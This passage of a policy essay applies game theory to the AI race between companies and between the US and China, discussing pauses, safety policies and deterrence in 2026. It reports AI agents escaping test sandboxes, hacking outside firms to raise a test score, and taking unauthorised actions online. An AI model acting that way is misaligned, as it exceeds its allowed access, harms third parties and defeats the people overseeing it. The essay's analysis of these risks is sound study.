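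An executive told TIME more bluntly, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the new policy. It wrote that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. One such requirement was security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible".

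A company would have reason to drop a promise to pause in a game of chicken, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so the decision alone is weak evidence of which game it is playing. The promises that replaced the promise to pause are better evidence.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or no longer has a significant lead |
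| All its close competitors have strong protections | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

A company that holds back when its rivals are careful and carries on when they aren't is acting like a player in a stag hunt. In chicken, it would do the opposite, pushing ahead when its rivals are careful and giving way to a careless one.

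However, Anthropic gives up little at present by making these promises. It has to match its close competitors only if it has "strong evidence" about every one of them, and it has to slow down as the leader only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is near. Anthropic judges the evidence itself. A company that secretly preferred to race whatever its rivals did could have signed the same document and expected never to have to act on it. In April Anthropic added that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which was already true and commits it to nothing.

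The change may also have reduced trust. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. That loss of trust would matter a great deal in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best move only if the others cooperate too, but little in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises never change anyone's best move.

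Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which is an encouraging precedent. In chicken, one company's restraint should encourage the others to press on. This looks more like the races in which a careful rival makes a team more careful, although publishing a framework in 2023 was a much smaller sacrifice than halting a training run in 2026.

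### OpenAI "blinks first"

The closest thing to a real test of the chicken model began in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Reveals the Hugging Face attack | |
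| 14 August | | Says that it won't need to pause if its safeguards are followed |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some training, and keeps its largest planned run on hold | |
| 1 September | | Has paused some training, according to news reports |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| 12–13 September | Altman joins the call for a slowdown | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 25–26 September | Pauses more training and testing after another escape | |
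| 1 October | Resumes | |
| 19 November | | Sells shares to the public for the first time |
| 30 November | Proposes shared safety standards | Delays training its next model by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first pause: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research computers from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring.

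The September pause had a similar cause. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the internet address filtering and reached a public chatbot. When OpenAI argued that the training was safe, it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

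OpenAI paused because of what its own models had done. A player in chicken would yield because a rival refused to stop, and neither explanation includes such a refusal.

The press nevertheless saw a contest of nerve. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If this had been chicken, Anthropic should have raced ahead once OpenAI paused. Instead, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported about two weeks later in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that it had paused too. Nolan (2026) specifies in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies had halted reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own models had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet, so it may have been reacting to those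 and not to OpenAI, though OpenAI's example may still have made the decision easier.

It is hard to find anyone who gained from OpenAI's pause. OpenAI said that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. But it released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause, and five days later it revealed that an even stronger model had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI had lost its place in the race.

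Anthropic's share sale is the best candidate for a win in the game of chicken. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, while Anthropic went ahead with its own in November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. This fits the game of chicken, but it is doubtful that Anthropic raised the money because of OpenAI's caution, since Anthropic was already preparing its sale before September and had paused some of its own training.

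The pauses are a weak test for other reasons. They covered only part of each company's work, and as Axios noted in August, "neither is stopping". They were also hard for rivals to exploit. Altman had mentioned by late July that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause some training, but OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) suggests that OpenAI announced the wider September pause only around 25 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days of suspension up to 1 October, apparently starting from the day of the escape. Rivals knew about the wider pause for only about six of those days, too few for a company that plans its training runs months ahead to do much.

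### Two weeks or a year

How much a company loses by pausing alone depends on how long the pause lasts, so the same two companies can be playing different games over a short pause and a long one.

Suppose two companies are equally likely to finish first, and the gap between their finishing dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26 weeks. If one company pauses for two weeks, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 47%. A six-week pause lowers it to 41% and a one-year pause to 2%. As in earlier examples, a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory −1 and catastrophe −10, and only the first system finished affects the outcome. Each company uses any pause to make its own AI safer.

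| Length of pause | How it changes a company's own risk | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 10% to 5% | −0.73 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1 | Harmony |
| One year | 10% to 0% | −0.12 | 0 | −1.83 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| One year | 5% to 0% | 0.42 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A company with a 10% risk gains by pausing alone for two weeks if the pause brings its risk below about 8.9%. A six-week pause has to bring the risk below 6.3% to be worthwhile. Pausing alone for a year is a mistake even if it makes the company's AI perfectly safe, because the rival almost certainly finishes first.

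This matches the record fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused alone for days or weeks after finding a specific problem they could fix, and they ask for collective action when they discuss anything longer. Neither pattern requires chicken. (The calculation leaves chicken out by assuming that haste adds no danger of its own.)

It also suggests that the calm of 2026 might not last. If the standard deviation were four weeks instead of 26, because both companies could tell the finish was near, a two-week pause would cut the chance of winning to 31%. The company would then be slightly worse off for pausing, even if the pause entirely removed its own risk. Companies that pause readily now might stop doing so when it matters most, much as the teams in Intelligence Rising cut corners at the end.

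### Everyone asks everyone to slow down

Anthropic called for a coordinated global pause or slowdown on 4 June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They were asking for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

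They also acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took this as proof of a prisoner's dilemma. But companies that would lose out by slowing down alone could equally be in a stag hunt. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Someone who thinks survival is at stake presumably wouldn't want to break an agreement that everyone else had joined. Gao was speaking as an employee, though, and OpenAI might rank the outcomes differently. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, which ties the company to it more closely than the signatures do.

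In September company leaders made similar calls themselves. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The following weekend Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow how fast the best models improve. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours, according to Connor Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

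Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That description fits a stag hunt better, because in a real prisoner's dilemma each company would want to take advantage of the other's restraint, so assurance wouldn't help.

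These calls are the clearest evidence that the companies are not playing chicken. A company trying to win at chicken should hide any willingness to stop, because a rival that knows about it can safely keep going. OpenAI instead said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again, and Amodei wrote on 30 November that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Each company may hope to talk the others into slowing down while it carries on, which would fit both chicken and a prisoner's dilemma. The companies' own pauses are weak evidence against this, but they were too short to rule it out.

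Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to reassure each other. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Companies in a stag hunt need to tell each other what they will do, but these plaintiffs treat such announcements as evidence of a conspiracy.

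A few days before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in a post that Curi and colleagues quote. Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that training would not start until at least January. The essay announcing the delay also gives the company's reasons for continuing to develop AI. Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must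 not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely.

Coxon's charge and Amodei's defence are both consistent with a stag hunt between companies that don't trust each other. One would also expect the charge if Anthropic were in a prisoner's dilemma and presenting it as a stag hunt. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay, while its rivals were free to continue, is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. If Anthropic held back for much longer after its rivals had verifiably held back, that would be good evidence.

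### Money, staff and disbelief

Much of this behaviour may have little to do with strategy. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Martin considers this reaction a strong incentive to keep going, even for a company that sincerely wants to slow down. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was less charitable and wrote of a "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

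The profit motive can explain the pauses as well as the race. A company whose agents break into other businesses may lose customers and face lawsuits, so even one that cared only about profit might pause to repair its defences. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its record share sale, but that timing is weak evidence of its motive, and new shareholders can punish a company too.

Companies also face pressure from their employees. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Its head of safety systems, head of ethics and chief futurist had already gone. If worried researchers prefer careful companies, a company that pauses alone loses time but may keep its staff, which makes pausing less of a disadvantage. Seeming reckless, the classic way to win at chicken, would drive these researchers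 to a rival.

Staff can also push the other way. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon, who had worked at both companies, also said Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible laboratory. This is the "safer if we do it" argument again. A former employee's opinion can't establish what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it is similar to Anthropic's own worry that pausing would let the least careful developers set the pace.

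*Making Sense of the Death Race* considers a version about individual employees. A researcher at OpenAI may think that the company will probably destroy the world with or without them, so they might as well have the salary, the status and a chance of being on the winning side. If everyone reasons like this, the company keeps all the people it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares think such explanations are partly true but "somewhat overdoing things", and that people who like game theory give them too much weight.

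Their own explanation relies mostly on ordinary human failings. First, people get used to risk. Engineers generally aim to build bridges with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss risks of 10%, which is ten thousand times higher. Anaesthetists once accepted death rates more than a hundred times today's, apparently because they looked low compared with those of surgery. Founders also tend to be optimists, and those who took the danger most seriously in 2015 didn't start AI companies. Finally, people can say that AI may kill everyone without feeling it as they would a threat to a friend.

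Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt the claim that companies must race because China would otherwise win, since nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. The rival in the founding emails is Google, which partly supports their point. But Chinese developers were much less prominent in 2015, so the change of rival could be a sensible response to events or a new excuse for an old decision.

The people who proposed this account knew many of the founders, but they admit it is largely guesswork about what other people feel. It is largely compatible with game theory, because someone who doesn't quite believe in the crash will go straight in almost any game. The two accounts differ most in what they imply about the effect of new evidence. If companies race only because their rivals do, a frightening incident should change little until the rivals change too, but if they race because the danger doesn't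 feel real, the incident alone might slow one of them down.

The summer of 2026 fits the second account better. OpenAI's rivals and investors gave it as much reason to race in August as in June, but by August it had seen its own agents break into another company. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The threat to OpenAI's business could also have led to the pause, and the pause lasted only two weeks. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares would probably expect the people running these companies to slow down after a shock and speed up again as it wore off.

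## Does chicken explain what states do?

The United States and China compete in AI, but they haven't behaved much like players in a game of chicken. American officials talk about winning a race while letting China buy some advanced American chips, and China's main AI plans barely mention artificial general intelligence, the supposed goal of the race. A game of chicken could still develop if one government threatened to attack the other's most advanced AI project.

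### The case for racing

The best-known argument that the United States must race comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It goes roughly like this:

1. Once AI can match human experts, it will speed up AI research itself. Aschenbrenner expected vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, a post on an online forum.
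2. Superintelligence will speed up every other kind of research too, including weapons research. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner concludes that it will give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage".
3. China can still catch up, partly by theft. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes a prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.
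4. If China gets there first, it could set up a totalitarian world order that nobody could ever remove.
5. The United States should therefore get there first, guard its secrets and keep a healthy lead.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for extra safety work and then negotiate international safety rules from a strong position.

The first half of this plan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States has to race because China will race whatever happens. The second half assumes a game of chicken, in which China accepts American terms once it falls far enough behind, like a driver who sees that the other won't swerve. Much of the disagreement about the plan is over whether China would accept those terms.

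### The suicide region

Economists who study investment usually expect uncertainty to make people wait. Suppose a factory costs 10 to build and will be worth either 20 or 4, with equal probability. Building it now earns 2 on average. If the owner can learn the factory's value by waiting a year, and then builds only if it is 20, the average gain is 5. Waiting is valuable because it lets the owner avoid a mistake, and it is more valuable when the possible mistake is worse.

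In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) explains how a race to AGI could remove this reward. If the winner takes everything, a country that waits may have nothing left to win. If a catastrophe would harm everyone, waiting doesn't protect a country from its rival's mistakes.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI to the first country to deploy it, I the cost of building it, D the harm that ruin would do to each country, and r the chance of ruin. If the country in second place gets nothing, the payoffs are

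first to deploy: (1 − r)V − rD − I

second: −rD

The expected harm from ruin, rD, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever

(1 − r)V > I,

however bad ruin would be. But deploying is better than having no AGI at all only if

(1 − r)V > I + rD.

Tan's "suicide region" covers the cases that meet the first condition but not the second. In these cases, each country expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway because it would lose more if its rival deployed first.

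Suppose the prize is worth 10, building it costs 1 and each country would lose 100 in a ruin. The suicide region then covers every risk between about 8% and 90%. At a risk of 20%, the first country to deploy gets −13 on average and the other gets −20, though both would get 0 if neither deployed. If ruin were ten times worse, the region would start at a risk of 0.9% and still end at 90%. Making ruin worse therefore widens the region without making either country more willing to wait.

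In Tan's model, the chance of ruin falls as safety research continues, according to

r = e^(−λτ),

where τ is the number of years spent on research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5, the risk is 61% after one year and 8% after five. With the payoffs above, a country without a rival would wait at least five years before deploying. Two rivals would each be willing to deploy after about two and a half months.

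If each country thinks it is more careful than the other, D no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to hurry. A country that thinks its own risk is 5 percentage points lower than its rival's expects to gain another 5 by going first, which is half the value of the prize.

In the model, though, the fear of ruin can still lead each country to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. At a risk of 20%, if both countries race and are equally likely to win, each gets −16.5 on average. The four payoffs are then R = 0, T = −13, P = −16.5 and S = −20, which is the order of a stag hunt. The same order holds throughout the suicide region. (This classification is not in Tan's paper.)

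Tan responds to a similar finding by Abraham and colleagues by arguing that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The distinction is fair, but it means that the prospect of ruin fails to deter a country only if that country is sure its rival will deploy.

Tan's contrast with nuclear weapons has the same limitation. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits gets peace because its rival is waiting too, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. If a country in the AI race could also expect its rival to wait, a worse catastrophe would make it more willing to wait.

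### Would winning make a country safer?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept Aschenbrenner's main assumptions but reach the opposite conclusion. They suppose that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. On these assumptions, a country that raced would face three dangers in turn.

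The United States would first have to avoid a war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could escape this danger only if China didn't understand what was at stake, which contradicts the assumptions; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for one so large; or if China expected to win the race itself, in which case the United States can't count on winning.

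The country that built the AI would then have to keep control of it. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. The advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals could keep up. Very fast progress would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI.

Finally, the country would have to remain a democracy. Whoever controlled the system would have as decisive an advantage over Congress, the courts and the American army as over China. If the country had an 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, independently of the others, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

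Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, so a country should hold back if it is at least 11% sure that its rival will. These numbers are illustrative, and they favor restraint. Katzke and Futerman also write that both countries would prefer no superintelligence if there were a "non-negligible" chance of any of the three disasters. That claim is too strong, because in the models discussed earlier, the chance had to pass a threshold that depended on the size of the prize. A government that expected an enormous prize might accept a risk of a few percent.

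They also give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States thinks its own superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of escaping control and threatening human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. A government with those values is on the borderline of being a king of the ashes. Holding back would be better if it thought Chinese domination less than half as bad as extinction and expected a Chinese system to stay under control. Holding back would also be better if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one from 20% to below 10%.

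*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and changes one payoff at a time.

| What changes | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A joint race is more dangerous than supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
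| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Racing lowers P because it leaves less time for safety work. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Laws, treaties and institutions are even harder to speed up than research. Racing also makes it harder to stop, so a test that reveals a dangerous system is less useful.

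They lower T because a small lead may not be enough for domination, and a large one may be hard to keep. They rate AI companies' security at about 2 or 3 out of 5, where 5 means a company can withstand the most capable state hackers. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They raise R because countries that cooperate can share safety research and are less likely to go to war.

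Only the order of these payoffs is supposed to matter, so the position of S is especially important. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, but their numbers don't reflect this. If P in the second row were −1 instead of 1, the game would be chicken. But a country racing alone can also cause a catastrophe, so T and S would have to fall too, and the result would depend on how much danger the second racer added. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, but the answer separates chicken from a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

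Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races may lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. They also answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would improve safety. For that to happen, they argue, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

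That last objection seems strongest to me, because a lead doesn't make anyone safer unless its owner uses it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues suggest a less demanding way to reduce the danger. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share its safety methods. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

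### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, suggested another way to prevent a race. They feared, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They compared this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which is very close to the attitude of a king of the ashes.

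Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that the great powers deter each other from building superintelligence, an arrangement they call "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a country that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project, by covert sabotage if possible, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by physical attacks on its data centres.

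The name resembles mutually assured destruction, but the method is brinkmanship. China couldn't easily convince the United States that it would start a nuclear war over a data centre, but it could threaten sabotage that might lead to nuclear war.

The difficulty appears in a version of the drivers' game where finishing the project is worth 1 to the builder and −1 to its rival, and a war is worth −10 to each. An attack returns both to 0 unless it starts a war.

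| Risk that an attack starts a war | Value of attacking, for the rival | Would the rival attack rather than lose? | How sure of an attack must the builder be before it stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | Yes | 67% |
| 15% | −1.5 | No | 40% |

The threat of a mild attack is more credible but less frightening. At a 15% risk, both countries would rather give way than clash, but each would prefer that the other give way. That is a game of chicken, even if the race that led to it was a stag hunt. A rival that dreads losing can make a more frightening threat, because if it rates losing at −5, it would attack at any risk below 50%. The scheme therefore works best with governments closest to being kings of the ashes.

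Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several objections. As chips and algorithms improve, a developer might eventually not need a large data centre that a rival could find and attack. If AI also made projects much harder to hack, missiles might become the only threat left. A government could attack a building that it wrongly believed held a forbidden project. The threat also works only on leaders who already believe that superintelligence would be dangerous or decisive, and there may always be a leader who doesn't. Finally, countries might respond by training AI systems to police and overpower their rivals, which could make those systems more likely to seek power for themselves.

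They also reply that even a temporary delay would leave more time for safety research and diplomacy, and that countries would probably train AI to favour themselves with or without this kind of deterrence. They add that a race could lead to war too, so deterrence might still be the less dangerous choice, but they leave the question open.

Whether governments would carry out such attacks is also unclear. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might take that risk again if it saw its rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Players in Intelligence Rising often attacked the leader at about that point, though they had much less to lose than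 real governments.

### What governments have done

Under President Biden, American policy was fairly close to what Aschenbrenner's argument recommends. In October 2022 the government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Transformer, officials later came to think that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would have a lasting advantage. They tried to slow China down without slowing the United States, which isn't an option in a game where each player can only race or pause.

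The Trump administration still talks about a race, but it seems to be competing for worldwide use of American technology rather than to reach AGI first. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", but David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The government has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach lists the looser export controls among the ways events have departed from Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

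A government that expected superintelligence to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to sell its main rival the hardware for building it. Those sales make more sense if the game is deadlock rather than chicken. In deadlock, both sides expect large profits and see little danger, so neither wants a pause. The sales would also make sense, again without a game of chicken, if chip companies had more influence than national security officials.

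Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters that people survive, won't slow a race, because they only make ruin look worse and the severity of ruin cancels out. The events of 2026 were a small test of this. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models broke into outside systems, but President Trump played down the companies' calls for a slowdown and insisted, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The government's reaction fits Tan's prediction, but it fits equally well if the government didn't think the incidents were very serious. The incidents also did far less harm than the disasters Tan has in mind.

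Chinese policy fits the idea of a race to superintelligence even less well. According to Transformer, the government's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would probably require.

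The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies have much less money for it than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

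China seems to be pursuing a different goal and may not think it has lost anything. Its behavior could look like swerving, but a driver in chicken swerves to avoid a crash and knows that the other has won. Public plans are weak evidence of what a government is doing in secret, and Rendall and colleagues limit their conclusion to how China behaves "in public". The lack of a central computing project is better evidence because such a project would be harder to hide.

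Official statements about losing control of AI are more cooperative than the talk of a race, but they commit governments to little. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued in February 2025 that China and the United States could keep AI under control if they worked together. Several governments have given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear launches, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honor them. In spring 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks about AI, with Bessent leading them.

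Britain has gone further in public. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will seek such an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. This is weak evidence about which game the leaders of the race are playing, because a country that is unlikely to win has good reason to want the others to slow down in any game. Even Britain seems reluctant to go first. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

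### Who promoted the race?

AI companies have spent years telling Washington that it is in a race with China, often while asking for something. Transformer gives many examples:

- According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
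- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.
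- OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every request.

Aschenbrenner benefited too, by starting an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. Aschenbrenner may have sincerely believed the essay and simply invested in what it predicted. Wang's record is harder to interpret, because about six weeks after the advertisement, Wang, Hendrycks and Schmidt published their warning about bids for dominance.

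This is good evidence that companies used the story to win contracts and resist regulation, but weaker evidence that they created it. American alarm began in 2017, after China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and some of the officials behind the export controls had studied the dangers of AI for years. The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic invoked China to argue for stricter controls on chips, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling them. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded research groups that helped shape Biden's policy.

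### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think countries were in a race to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many companies published their models. They argued that if the United States raced anyway, it might convince China that it had to race too.

How much such talk matters depends on the game. In their final table, a country should hold back if it is at least one-third sure that its rival will. Suppose both governments start out 50% sure. If a lobbying campaign cuts one government's confidence to 30%, that government will race, and the other will follow once it notices. In a prisoner's dilemma, the campaign would change nothing, because both would have raced anyway. In chicken, the rival would do the opposite, because a government convinced that the other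 will never stop should give way.

Promising to win no matter what therefore makes sense with China only if the game is chicken. In a stag hunt, it gives China a reason to race. There is a little evidence of this second effect. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

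One remark at a conference can't show how Chinese leaders reacted. They had heard American talk of a race for about eight years by then, and their published plans still don't aim at superintelligence. If the talk has created a race so far, it has done so mainly in the United States, where fear of China helped justify the chip controls and gave companies an argument against regulation. China might respond differently if it came to believe that superintelligence was close and that the United States intended to use it for domination.

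## What would let every competitor slow down?

Each game needs a different remedy. In a stag hunt, the competitors already want to hold back together, so each only needs assurance that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to enforce a pause, because each competitor gains by racing even if it is certain its rival will pause. In chicken, the competitors need either a penalty that makes racing alone unattractive or a fair way to settle who yields.

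The table returns to the earlier examples, in which a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory −1 and catastrophe −10.

| Game | Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Is a guarantee that the rival will pause enough? | Penalty that makes pausing best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 20% | 20% | Yes | Above 0.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5% | 10% | No | Above 0.45 |
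| Chicken | 5% | 20% | No | Above 0.45 |

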